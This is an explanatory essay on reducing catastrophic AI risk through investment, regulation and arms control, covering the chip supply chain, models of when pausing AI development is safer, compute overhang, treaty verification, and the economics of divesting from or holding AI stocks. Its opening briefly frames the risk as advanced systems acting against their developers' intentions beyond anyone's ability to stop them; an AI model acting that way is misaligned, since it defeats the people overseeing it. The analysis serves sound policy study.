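# Investment, regulation and arms control as ways to reduce AI risk

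## How money, rules and treaties act on AI risk

The risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that very capable systems cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse them or because they act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop them. There are three main ways to reduce this risk. Investors can move money towards or away from the firms that make AI possible. Governments can regulate the developers on their territory. Rival states can agree on limits that bind all of them.

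Investment, regulation and arms control all affect AI risk through the same causal chain. Money pays for chips, data centres and electricity, which provide *compute*, the computing capacity that developers use to train, study and run AI models. Compute and research together produce more capable models, and capability brings risk. An intervention early in the chain lowers risk only if its effect lasts through every later step.

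### From investors' money to capable models

Only a handful of firms occupy the early links.

| Link | Main firms | What they sell | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML | Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | TSMC and the memory makers |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | Chip designers |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | Processor wafers, and the packaging that joins processor and memory | Chip designers |
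| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD; Google and Amazon, largely for their own data centres | Finished AI chips | Cloud companies and AI developers |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Computing time in data centres | AI developers and other businesses |
| AI development | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | Access to models | Consumers and businesses |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require. Each machine costs about $200 million, according to *AI Chip Supply Chain*, a map by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. Later in the supply chain, the bottleneck changes from year to year. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, places it in TSMC's packaging in late 2024 and early 2025 and in memory after that, with the memory shortage likely to last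 through 2027. Processor wafers limited production less, because the four big US chip designers used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge supply in 2024 and 2025 and could get more by outbidding phone and PC makers.

Extra spending at a link in the chip supply chain with spare capacity brings more chips fairly soon. If the link has no spare capacity, the money mostly raises prices until somebody builds a new plant, which is presumably why large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even for its ASML machines. Even with enough capacity there is a delay. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* puts the fabrication of a processor roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

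Rules can act on the same links. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, worth some $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers. New US export controls then effectively closed that market. The four US designers, which were raising production at the same time, absorbed the memory and took nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of 2025. A control at one link can therefore move compute from one country to another without much changing the total.

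The effect of compute on capability is less well measured. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects slower growth in compute to slow AI progress, because compute correlates strongly with what models can do. Estimating how much slower also requires the *research elasticity*, the percentage change in the pace of progress when research compute changes by one percent. The economist Li Gan assumes a value of one half in his model of AI development, so that four times the research compute gives twice the pace. Developers can also choose to use the same data centre to serve customers, build stronger models or study how to make models safe.

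Investment acts at the start of the chain, by changing how much gets built. National regulation acts mainly at the stage where developers turn compute into capability. A law can require them to run certain tests before they train or release a model, for example. Export controls are an exception, because they act earlier, on the chips. An international agreement can act at any of these points. Unlike investment or national regulation, it can commit rivals to holding back together, so that one country's restraint doesn't simply let another take the lead.

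### State hazard and step hazard

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a way to test whether anything that slows AI makes the world safer by limiting capability. Gan measures danger by a monthly *hazard*, the probability that a catastrophe strikes in a given month if none has struck before. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard. At one percent a month, the cumulative hazard over a year is 0.12, which corresponds to a probability of about 11 percent that a catastrophe strikes within the year.

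Gan splits this hazard in two. *State hazard* comes from running a model that already exists, and it builds up with every month of use. *Step hazard* comes from training a more capable successor, which may behave in ways that nobody has foreseen. It grows with the distance that capability advances, however long the advance takes. Leaving safety research out for the moment, the cumulative hazard H of a development path is

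H = ∫ h(F) · t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

where F is capability, h(F) is the state hazard per month at that capability, t′(F) is the time spent per unit of capability, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit. Slower development makes t′(F) larger and so raises the first term. Time does not appear in the second term at all. On this accounting, delay that produces no safety knowledge makes things worse.

The terms "state risk" and "step risk" come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), although he divided the risks differently. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that, in Bostrom's sense, a state risk is one the world runs simply by staying as it is, such as an asteroid strike, while the creation of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is a step risk, a one-time spike in risk. Gan applies both terms to AI itself. Anyone judging a delay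 has to count the extra months of exposure both to existing AI models and to pandemics, wars and other dangers that a safe superintelligence might have helped to prevent.

### When slower is safer

Delay pays through safety research. Gan treats the results of such research as a stock of knowledge that scales down both hazards at every later level of capability. The value of one month's pause is then roughly

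v = m · A − w

where m is the knowledge that the month adds, A is all the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of standing still with the present model.

His numbers come from a scenario in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during that time. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.117. Near the end, a pause adds risk because the current model has become dangerous to keep running and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. This happens from month 15.9 if the developer does the usual amount of safety research during the pause, and from month 14.8 if it serves customers and does no dedicated safety research. A 12-month pause at the beginning, with research compute moved into safety work, cuts the chance of catastrophe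 from 75 to 15 percent.

These figures depend on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, and Gan notes that median estimates of the danger in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent. He also fitted m to one of the group's judgments, since nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. The form of the condition stays the same if the numbers change. Slowing down is safer when the time goes into research that works, most of the danger still lies ahead, and the models already running are fairly harmless.

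The AI Futures Project believes these conditions hold well enough to justify a long delay. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### Compute overhang

A pause on AI development might not stop chips from improving. *Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines *overhang* as how much leading developers could quickly raise capabilities if they wanted to and the rules allowed it, mainly by training with more compute. The worry is that if governments banned all progress in AI capabilities for five years while hardware kept improving, developers could train on far more compute than anyone had used before as soon as the ban ended, and capabilities might jump.

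AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found no earlier cases of overhang. This is a weak reason for doubt, because governments have seldom halted a technology worldwide while its main input kept improving. One reader offered warship building as a counter-example, which by the reader's own count grew nearly tenfold in scale in four years.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2023) points out that people who cite overhang often conflate two claims, that a pause would do net harm and that it would help less than it first appears to. The second claim is much easier to defend, and someone who accepts it can still favour a pause. The post also treats the chip shortage of the time as strong evidence against a sudden jump after a pause, because a lack of hardware would continue to hold developers back. A reader objected that chips would improve in the meantime.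 If each of three new generations were four times as good as the last, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause. The arithmetic is right, but one generation a year is optimistic, since Nvidia took about two years to produce the single generation from which the reader drew the factor of four.

In Gan's model, a developer can use a stock of new chips to proceed more cautiously or to go faster. Compute in his scenario doubles every six months, so a developer that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. Or it can restart with the full half and race. Two of his 12-month pauses give a rough idea of the difference. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the developer returns to its original pace after the pause, and 20 percent if it restarts with the full half. The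 second pause also begins six weeks later, so the restart may not explain the whole gap.

Under Gan's definition, step hazard depends only on the distance climbed, so a faster climb does not add to it. A faster climb does harm by leaving less time to learn between levels. Anyone who thinks a sudden jump is dangerous in itself, say because institutions cannot adjust, has to reject this definition. They then have a further reason to want slow development and a reason to fear a pause that ends badly.

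The size of the overhang also depends on investors, though Gan takes the growth of compute as given. If suppliers expected a long pause with few buyers at the end, they would presumably build less, and fewer chips would be available when the pause ended.

### The case for speed

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the strongest recent argument for moving quickly. He starts with the people who would die during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing that a superintelligence might cure. Suppose the average person alive today has 40 years left, and successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises expected lifespan as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is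 greater than 40, which means x must be below about 97 percent. If success would only raise the average from 40 years to 60, launching would still increase expected lifespan at any risk below one in three.

When Bostrom's model lets safety research reduce the risk over time, the best course under many settings is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. He argues that researchers now have to study weaker systems as stand-ins, whereas with the real system in a constrained environment they could probe it directly, and safety would improve quickly for a while. He adds that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

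Bostrom's pause comes later than Gan's partly because Gan's baseline assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that early lessons keep their value for later models. When Gan lets productivity triple over the period and half of the early knowledge fade, the best start for a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. Changing either assumption alone hardly changes the best start. A late pause also requires state hazard to be low enough that a very capable system is safe to keep while people study it.

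The larger limitation is that Bostrom considers only people who already exist and leaves future generations to later work. He notes that his 2003 paper found that very long delays could be right for someone who gives those generations weight. Existing people disagree too. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, writing at 58, says he worries about being killed in an AI catastrophe before 65 and calls the accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances.

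One argument for faster technological progress takes future people into account. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) examines the common view that concern for the long term should favour slower technology. In an earlier paper, as Bostrom summarises it, Aschenbrenner argued that humanity may be in a dangerous period, able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. On this argument, faster growth would shorten that period and could raise the odds of long-run survival, even while raising near-term risk. The argument is strong if most of the danger is state risk. But in 2014 Bostrom thought the state risks of waiting were low compared with the step risk of AI, and so considered faster progress in computer hardware undesirable, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on his book.

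### What an arms-control analogy can do

Critics compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom opens his 2026 paper by comparing it instead to risky surgery for a heart disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The surgery analogy assumes there is an illness to cure, while the roulette analogy assumes there is none. Each therefore assumes an answer to the question in dispute and can't be used as evidence for it.

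Comparisons with nuclear and other arms control need the same care. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) handles one well, drawing on an official US assessment from 1989 of how to verify START, the strategic nuclear weapons treaty then under negotiation with the Soviet Union. The assessment separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation matters strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan uses these tasks to motivate terms for an AI agreement, such as declared computing sites, training records that inspectors can audit, and agreed inspections. He treats whether such measures would work on AI as a separate question.

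In Gan's model, installed compute keeps growing while both sides observe a pause, so a country that cheats in the second year catches up faster than one that cheats in the first. As under START, countries would need to respond to cheating in time, but a response time fixed when the treaty is signed would become too slow.

Failures of past arms control treaties can be as useful to the drafters of an AI treaty as successes. A reader's comment on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. According to the reader, the United States built better ships within the weight limits, Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its vessels and Japan eventually left. A forum comment is poor evidence about naval history, which would itself be poor evidence about data centres. Drafters could still use the example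 to check whether a cap on compute would push effort into better algorithms, which chips fall outside the definitions, how an inspector would catch a false declaration, and what the other parties could still do after a withdrawal.

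## What buying shares in a chip maker does

When someone buys Nvidia shares through a broker, the money goes to the investor who sells them, not to Nvidia. The trade takes place on the *secondary market*, where people trade existing shares and bonds. The same is true for shares in TSMC, Micron or any other listed company in the chip supply chain. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017) notes that some people outside economics mistake buying shares for giving the company the money. A purchase can affect the company only indirectly, through the share price.

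### From the share price to the company

A buyer who has to pay slightly more than the last price to find a seller pushes up the share price. If the price stays higher, the chip maker can raise a given sum, buy another firm with stock or pay staff in shares while giving up a smaller part of the company. Lenders may also offer it slightly better terms.

Economists usually describe these effects in terms of the *cost of capital*, the return that investors require before they will fund a company. If the share price rises while expected profits stay the same, investors are accepting a lower return on each dollar, so projects that would have earned slightly too little become worth doing. Selling shares has the opposite effect. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, see only two ways in which *divestment*, selling or refusing to hold a company's securities because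 of what it does, could change the company's behaviour. It could raise the cost of capital, or the new owners might use their votes better than the old ones, which is unlikely when the sellers are the people who care most about the harm.

A high share price mostly helps companies that issue shares. Many large technology companies buy back more stock than they issue, and a higher price makes it more expensive for them to retire a given number of shares.

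A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write, estimated the effect of selling $300,000 of Microsoft stock. The number of Microsoft shares had fallen every year for several years, so a lower price would have saved the company money on buybacks, and the commenter looked at borrowing costs instead. The commenter assumed that the sale would lower the share price by one cent for one month, that a fall in the price from $300 to $100 would raise Microsoft's interest rate from 2 to 4 percent, and that a tenth of the company's spending went to AI. On these assumptions, the sale would cost Microsoft about $5,000 in interest and reduce its AI spending by about $500. The inputs are guesses, and the commenter thought that both the one cent and the one month were too high.

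The share price can still affect investment when a company buys back its shares, though. A company with spare cash can compare the return on a new product with the return on its own shares. A higher share price lowers the return on buybacks, which makes the new product slightly more attractive by comparison. It also drains some cash from the company, but if the company has plenty, probably only the first effect matters. That effect depends on managers adjusting their plans to small changes in the share price.

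### How far a purchase moves the price

In the simplest textbook model, a share is worth its future dividends, and a purchase that reveals no news about the company doesn't change the price. If a buyer did push the price up, other investors would sell and switch to a similar stock. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) reports that buying 1 percent of a company's shares raises the price by a thousandth of a percent or less in standard models, but by around 1 percent in the empirical studies it collects.

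Several of those studies looked at what happens when a stock joins an index. Funds that track the index then have to buy the stock whatever they think of it, so investors learn little about the company's prospects from those purchases. The studies estimate that buying 1 percent of a company's shares raises the share price by 0.7 to 2.5 percent, so $1 of purchases adds about $1 to the company's market value. Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, reached a similar figure from a model of how buy and sell orders meet in a market. In his model, the effect is larger for volatile stocks and smaller for stocks that change hands often. Nvidia's stock is both volatile and heavily traded, so it isn't obvious whether $1 of purchases should add more or less than $1 to its market value.

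Gabaix and Koijen themselves estimate a larger effect for the whole stock market. They find that moving $1 from bonds into stocks raises the market's total value by about $5, with estimates between $3 and $8. Their explanation is that many funds have to keep a fixed share of their money in stocks. Suppose one fund owns the entire stock market and has to hold 80 percent stocks and 20 percent bonds. Its clients pay in $1.25, and it tries to spend $1 of this on stocks. There are no more stocks to buy, so prices rise until its stocks are worth $5 more. The $5 gain and the new $1.25 then match the required split of 80 to 20.

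Few economists expected this. Before the paper came out, Gabaix and Koijen asked 192 people on Twitter and 102 connected with an online finance seminar how much the total value of the stock market would change if a fund moved $1 billion from bonds into stocks. The median answer in both groups was zero.

The one-for-one figure applies to an investor who sells other stocks to buy Nvidia. An investor who sells bonds to buy Nvidia also raises the prices of other stocks slightly.

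The effect also has to last, because companies plan chips and factories years ahead. Gabaix and Koijen's data are consistent with a long-lasting effect for the market as a whole. For single stocks, however, *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) cites work by Coval and Stafford, who found that when mutual funds sold stocks because clients were withdrawing money, the stocks those funds held in common fell and later recovered. Davies and Van Wesep (2015), in *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment*, give another reason to expect the effect to fade. If divestment lowers the price, those who divest earn lower returns than those who buy from them, so they control a shrinking share of the market's wealth. Davies and Van Wesep also find that under standard pay schemes, a divestment campaign gives executives a reason to do more harm.

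### The cost of capital when many investors sell

A campaign could have an effect that one investor can't. Berk and van Binsbergen model a market in which some investors refuse to hold harmful companies. The other investors then have to hold more of those companies than they otherwise would, and they want a higher return for the extra risk. In their slides from 2023, Berk and van Binsbergen approximate the rise in the harmful companies' cost of capital, relative to other companies, as

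ΔR = MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

MRP is the extra yearly return that investors require for holding stocks instead of safe assets. V is the targeted companies' share of the market, γ is the fraction of wealth belonging to investors who refuse to hold their stock, and ρ is the correlation between their returns and other companies' returns.

Berk and van Binsbergen set MRP at 6 percent, V at 27 percent, γ at 2 percent and ρ at 0.93, which gives 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). An earlier version of the paper gave 0.35, the figure Berk cites in an interview with Gelfand (2021), *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*. Either number is far too small to change a company's plans. The effect is small in large part because the two groups of stocks are highly correlated, so other investors give up little by holding more of one and less of the other.

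The estimate for γ is open to dispute. Industry groups that represent socially conscious investors have put it as high as 33 percent, which would raise the effect on the cost of capital to 10.6 basis points. Berk told Gelfand that at least 86 percent of investors would have to join to raise the cost of capital by a full percentage point.

AI companies may be harder to replace in a portfolio than the companies in this calculation. Suppose they make up 30 percent of the market and have a correlation of 0.8 with the rest of it. The formula then gives 1.3 basis points if investors with 2 percent of wealth refuse to hold them, and 7.2 if investors with 10 percent refuse. These three inputs are assumptions, but the result would still be small if they were quite different.

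The formula assumes that other investors readily buy what the campaigners sell, which Gabaix and Koijen dispute. Under their one-for-one figure, if investors with 2 percent of wealth join the same campaign and sell about 2 percent of the targeted companies' shares, the price falls by 2 percent. To turn a price change into a change in the cost of capital, Berk and van Binsbergen divide it by the stock's *duration*, roughly the average wait in years for the money that the stock will pay out. With an assumed duration of 25 years, the cost of capital rises by 8 basis points, about 18 times what the formula gives. Gabaix and Koijen also list studies of purchases spread over whole groups of similar stocks, which found a price effect closer to five-for-one. At that ratio, the cost of capital would rise by 40 basis points, enough to affect some decisions about an expensive new plant.

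Berk and van Binsbergen tested their prediction on the FTSE4Good index, which includes US companies that meet certain social and environmental standards. Joining or leaving the index changed a company's share price by about 0.24 percent, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. But the largest fund that tracks the index held only about $12 billion in 2021, when the US stock market was worth about $50 trillion. A fund of that size would buy roughly 0.03 percent of each company that joined. Even if buying 1 percent of a company raised its share price by 1 percent, the fund's purchase would raise the price by only 0.03 percent. Unless many other investors follow the index, the test is too weak to tell the two theories apart.

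### A small investor and a $5 billion fund

The table below traces the effect of two purchases of existing Nvidia shares on the speed of AI progress. The one-for-one price effect comes from the studies that Gabaix and Koijen collected, and the research elasticity of one half is Gan's assumption. The other inputs are round numbers assumed for the example.

| Step | Assumption | $10,000 purchase | $5 billion purchase |
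|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Nvidia bought | Nvidia is worth $5 trillion | 0.0000002% | 0.1% |
| Rise in the share price | One-for-one, and the rise lasts | 0.0000002% | 0.1% |
| Yearly cost to Nvidia of the higher price | It buys back $40 billion of stock a year and pays staff $8 billion in stock | $64 | $32 million |
| Fall in the cost of capital | Duration of 25 years | 0.0000008 basis points | 0.4 basis points |
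| Extra investment by Nvidia each year | It normally invests $25 billion, and 10 percent more for each percentage point off its cost of capital | $20 | $10 million |
| Time gained in a year of AI progress | The world spends $1 trillion a year on AI compute, each extra dollar Nvidia invests counts as a dollar of this, and the research elasticity is one half | 0.0003 seconds | 2.6 minutes |

Most of the uncertain assumptions probably make the estimated effect too large. Nvidia doesn't turn every dollar it invests into a dollar of working compute, and while memory is scarce, it may not be able to produce more chips. If the share price returns to its earlier level after a few months, as prices did after the sales by mutual funds, most of the extra investment never happens. But companies might respond to the cost of capital more strongly than assumed in the example. Even if the final effect were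 ten times as large, the $5 billion fund would bring AI progress forward by less than half an hour a year.

Both investors cause about 0.2 cents of extra investment a year for each dollar of stock they hold. The small investor's effect is tiny because the purchase is small, and half a million such investors would together have the same effect as the fund. The same $5 billion would have a far larger effect as *primary capital*, money that reaches a company directly through new shares, bonds, loans or private funding rounds.

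### The first dollar of divestment

Even if owning shares has only a tiny effect, the cost of not owning them might be smaller still. In *Analyzing divestment* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the first dollar of divestment is extremely cost-effective, and that many people should therefore hold less stock in harmful companies.

The argument depends on the investor's loss growing with the square of the change to the portfolio, while the effect on the company grows only in proportion to the change. An investor who already has the best portfolio loses almost nothing by changing it slightly, because similar portfolios are nearly as good. For example, suppose an investor has $100,000, of which 8 percent is in Nvidia. A standard model of how investors trade off return against risk can estimate the loss, assuming a risk aversion of 3 and a yearly volatility of 40 percent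 for the part of Nvidia's return that other stocks don't share. In this model, moving $1,000 out of Nvidia is as bad for the investor as losing $2.40 a year. Moving all $8,000 has 8 times the effect on Nvidia, but is as bad as losing $154 a year, which is 64 times as much.

Christiano also suggested that funds designed for divestment, which hold some stocks and bet against others, could make it cheaper. A critic on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, quoted him as claiming that an investor could give up less than $1 to cut a harmful company's output by more than $5. The critic doubted that divestment moves prices much, or that prices change production much. But the main objection was that a good ratio on the first dollar is weak evidence of a large total benefit, because costs rise quickly and only an unusual audience would buy such funds.

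The critic's example was less convincing. Fossil fuels earn about $10 trillion a year worldwide and produce about 35 billion tonnes of emissions, which is roughly $285 of revenue per tonne. If each dollar an investor gave up removed $10 of revenue, avoiding a tonne of emissions would cost about $29. The critic thought avoiding emissions this way would be quite expensive even at that ratio, but many climate policies cost more. The main difficulty is that nobody could maintain a ratio of ten to one while shrinking a whole industry. Another participant applied the same ratio to AI and concluded that investors would have to give up around $10 billion to reduce the output of the largest technology companies by 1 percent.

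So Christiano's argument is sound for small changes. It gives someone with an ordinary portfolio a reason to hold somewhat less Nvidia, but not to spend much time or money on doing so. It also depends on the investor having no better use for the lost returns, which is the main point of dispute for people who donate their gains.

### Holding shares only if the company reforms

Even when divestment moves share prices, it gives a company no reason to improve if investors will avoid the company whatever it does. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2022) compares this blanket exclusion with a conditional strategy, in which the investor buys more of a harmful company's stock if the company takes a step to reduce the harm.

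In a model by Edmans and colleagues, the manager of a harmful company can take a corrective step that reduces both the harm and the company's value. The company also raises capital to expand, which increases both. A large investor who cares about harm and profit announces either that she will exclude the company or that she will buy its shares if the manager takes the corrective step. Excluding the company keeps its share price low, so it raises less money and expands less. Buying after the corrective step raises the price, which rewards the manager but also helps the company grow. The investor should use the conditional strategy if the step removes enough harm, and exclude the company otherwise. Edmans and colleagues suggest that exclusion may suit makers of controversial weapons, whose harm is hard to reduce, while the conditional strategy may suit fossil fuel companies, which can develop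 clean energy.

A chip maker could belong in either group. People who think the danger comes from the total amount of compute will see few steps Nvidia could take other than selling fewer chips. It could take several steps, such as stricter checks on buyers, to address the concerns of those more worried about who gets the chips or whether inspectors could one day check how developers use them. The case for a conditional strategy is much stronger on this second view.

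The manager also has to believe that the investor will keep her promise to buy shares if the company reforms. Once it has reformed, an investor who cares only about harm no longer wants to buy, because her purchase would help a still harmful company expand. The manager can foresee this and so doesn't reform. An investor who also wants profit has a reason to buy, which makes her promise credible. Caring more about harm can therefore lead to more harm. The investor is also more likely to exclude the company when outsiders can't easily tell whether it has reformed, because she then has to offer a larger reward.

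In the model, a trader who cares only about profit buys half the shares that the investor leaves. This weakens both strategies, but it offsets more of the effect of exclusion than of the conditional strategy. The investor must also be large enough to move the share price by an amount the manager cares about. That would be hard with Nvidia, since $5 billion moved its share price by 0.1 percent in the example above.

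Owners can also vote, which Berk and van Binsbergen recommend over selling. Edmans and colleagues describe a case in which voting worked. The fund Engine No. 1 put three climate-friendly directors on Exxon's board with a stake of only $40 million, although the campaign cost it $30 million.

### Selling, or holding and donating

Users of LessWrong and the EA Forum have repeatedly debated whether people who worry about AI should own AI stocks. One common defence of owning them is that companies such as Google and Microsoft have so much cash that their share prices don't affect what they spend on AI. A 2026 LessWrong post countered that large technology companies were expected to borrow hundreds of billions of dollars that year, so they evidently did need outside money.

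One commenter replied that investors could do far more good by holding the stocks and donating the gains. The commenter guessed that Nvidia would spend $2 trillion on building AI capacity over the next couple of years, or $1 trillion if governments or companies paused AI development. The proposed donation would go to METR, an organisation with about 35 employees that measures what AI models can do. In worlds where AI looks unacceptably dangerous, the commenter gave METR at least a 2.5 percent chance of contributing substantially to a pause, and supposed that its contribution would then account for a tenth of the result. The expected reduction in spending is

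0.025 × 0.1 × $1 trillion = $2.5 billion

If another $50 million doubled METR's effect, each dollar donated would remove $50 of spending. The commenter then supposed that someone invests $5 billion in Nvidia and that half of it goes directly into building AI capacity. A donation of $50 million, or 1 percent of the investment, would cancel that $2.5 billion. Holding Nvidia and donating the excess return would therefore remove more spending than it adds if the stock beats the alternative by more than 1 percent. Nvidia had beaten the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, by about 500 percent over the previous five years, so the commenter concluded that the strategy passed this test by a factor of more than 100.

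The commenter disclosed that they worked for METR, and added that there were probably better places to donate. Their employment matters because the result is proportional to two guesses, the chance that METR contributes to a pause and the size of its contribution.

Two of the commenter's other numbers overstate the harm and the profit from holding Nvidia stock. When someone buys existing shares, far less than half the money reaches the build-out. In the worked example above, the same $5 billion adds only $10 million a year, so holding the stock looks even less harmful. The 500 percent figure makes the stock look too profitable because a past return is a poor guide to a future one. An investor who expects Nvidia to beat the market by 5 percent a year would be ahead by about 28 percent after five years, which is 28 times what the 1 percent test requires, not 500 times. An investor who thinks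 the market already prices Nvidia correctly expects no excess return to donate and could give just as much from a portfolio without Nvidia.

The post's author objected that the result depended mostly on the assumptions about METR. The author also argued that AI companies can lobby too, and that if a dollar of lobbying for a pause has a large effect, a dollar spent against it might have an equally large one. The commenter answered that AI safety has several organisations worth funding, and that the best of them would need less than 1 percent of the claimed effect. That figure is correct for a 500 percent excess return, but at 28 percent the best organisation would need about 4 percent of the claimed effect. The author eventually accepted that holding shares and donating could make sense for someone confident enough in where the donation goes, but didn't have that confidence.

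Someone who sells the shares also has to put the money somewhere else. By the post author's count, AI developers and their suppliers made up nearly 30 percent of an S&P 500 index fund. The author preferred funds that hold smaller US companies or European companies, although ASML alone was almost 4 percent of the European fund.

### Holding shares as a hedge

Roth Tran gives a reason to hold a harmful company's stock even without expecting it to beat the market. If more people smoke, a charity that fights lung cancer needs more money, and tobacco companies are worth more. A charity that owns tobacco stock therefore has more to spend when it can do the most good. Roth Tran calls this *mission hedging*.

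In her model, a charity invests, finds out how widespread the harm is and what its investments have earned, and then spends everything on reducing the harm. For an endowment of one dollar, moving a little money from asset k to asset j changes the charity's expected success by

E[U′] · E[rⱼ − rₖ] + (βⱼ − βₖ) · Cov(U′, rₘ − r₀) + Cov(U′, εⱼ − εₖ)

per unit moved. U′ is how much good an extra dollar does, r is an asset's return, and β is how strongly the asset moves with the market, whose return is rₘ. The return on a safe asset is r₀, and ε is the part of an asset's return that is specific to it. The first term is the ordinary gain from a higher expected return, and the middle one covers the risk that the asset shares with the whole market. Mission hedging works through the last term, which is positive when asset j does especially well in the situations where money does the most good. Ordinary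 investors try to get rid of this company-specific risk by diversifying, while a charity may want more of it.

For AI, the strategy depends on whether money does more good when AI advances fast. Suppose a donor with $100 million thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that Nvidia triples in the fast case and halves in the slow one. An alternative investment grows by 75 percent in both cases, so the expected returns are equal. If a dollar does twice as much good under fast progress as under slow progress, holding Nvidia achieves 24 percent more than the alternative. If it does half as much good, holding Nvidia achieves 24 percent less. These numbers are invented, but they show that the hedge can do less good than the alternative if the donor is wrong about when money is more useful.

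Money might do less good if AI progresses quickly. In Gan's model, safety research is worth most early on, whereas the largest gains on AI stocks may come late. A participant in an EA Forum discussion similarly said that large profits might arrive only months before a catastrophe. But share prices can rise long before the technology matures, which would give donors time to spend the money. And some donors care about problems that would remain after AI has transformed the economy.

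An EA Forum post on a possible crash in AI stocks estimates how much divestment could cost. If AI companies went from 5 percent of the stock index to 50 percent, their shares would beat the index by about ten times. A donor who had held the index would then have a tenth as much money as one who had held only AI stocks, and a donor who had avoided AI stocks entirely would have about a twentieth. But if AI companies already make up 30 percent of the index, as in the 2026 count (which may define them more broadly than the post does), they can't beat it by more than about 3.3 times, even if they become the whole index.

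A hedge also pays less when AI advances slowly. Nvidia's share price has more than halved several times, including in 2022, and the EA Forum post warned that a crash could halve the wealth of some AI safety donors. This is partly how a hedge is meant to work, since a crash would probably come with slower progress and less urgent danger. A crash would still hurt organisations that had hired staff while prices were high.

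In her basic model, Roth Tran assumes that the investment doesn't itself increase the harm, though she later relaxes this assumption. The assumption is close to true for existing Nvidia shares. In an interview with the American Economic Association (2019), she said the strategy suits foundations that fight a specific activity, and that she wasn't arguing against divestment in general.

### Conflicts of interest and political signals

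Owning AI stocks could also change the owner's judgement. A participant in the EA Forum discussion argued that donors who got rich from AI companies will tend to give enough to safety work to feel good about it, but not enough to hurt those companies. They may keep putting off selling while the price rises, come to believe that dangerous AI is further away than it is, and oppose a pause that would wipe out their gains.

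Another participant suggested holding the stocks in a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can only go to charity, so that the donor can't profit personally. The critic replied that wanting to give away a billion dollars is also a bias. This seems right, and it especially weakens the case for holding and donating, because that strategy relies on the donor to judge which donations would do most to slow or restrain AI. Someone whose donations depend on Nvidia's share price has a conflict of interest when deciding whether to fund a campaign that would lower it. It is unclear how much good this bias prevents. A participant asked how large the damage would be compared with the extra donations, and the reply cited the danger of extinction but gave no estimate.

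Divestment might also work as a public statement. If well-known AI safety donors sold their AI stocks and explained why, politicians and journalists might take their warnings more seriously than if they were getting rich from the same companies. One forum participant who supports divestment sees it mainly as a signal, and thinks it is most useful when it comes from funds that supply companies with new capital. Another said that divestment from apartheid South Africa began small and grew until it had a large economic effect. But Edmans and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, which found that the campaign had a negligible effect on company valuations.

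A divestment campaign can influence governments even if it doesn't move share prices, as supporters of campaigns against financing weapons makers hope. But that influence comes from publicity, so an investor who quietly sells a few Nvidia shares contributes nothing to it.

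## When new capital speeds up AI development

Primary capital goes directly to a company, so its effect doesn't depend on a higher share price changing the company's plans, the weak step described in the previous section. But it can still fail to speed up AI if other investors would have supplied the same money, if there are no more chips to buy, or if the company uses its chips to serve customers instead of doing research.

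### Where the money came from in 2026

According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, most of it on data centres and the chips inside them.

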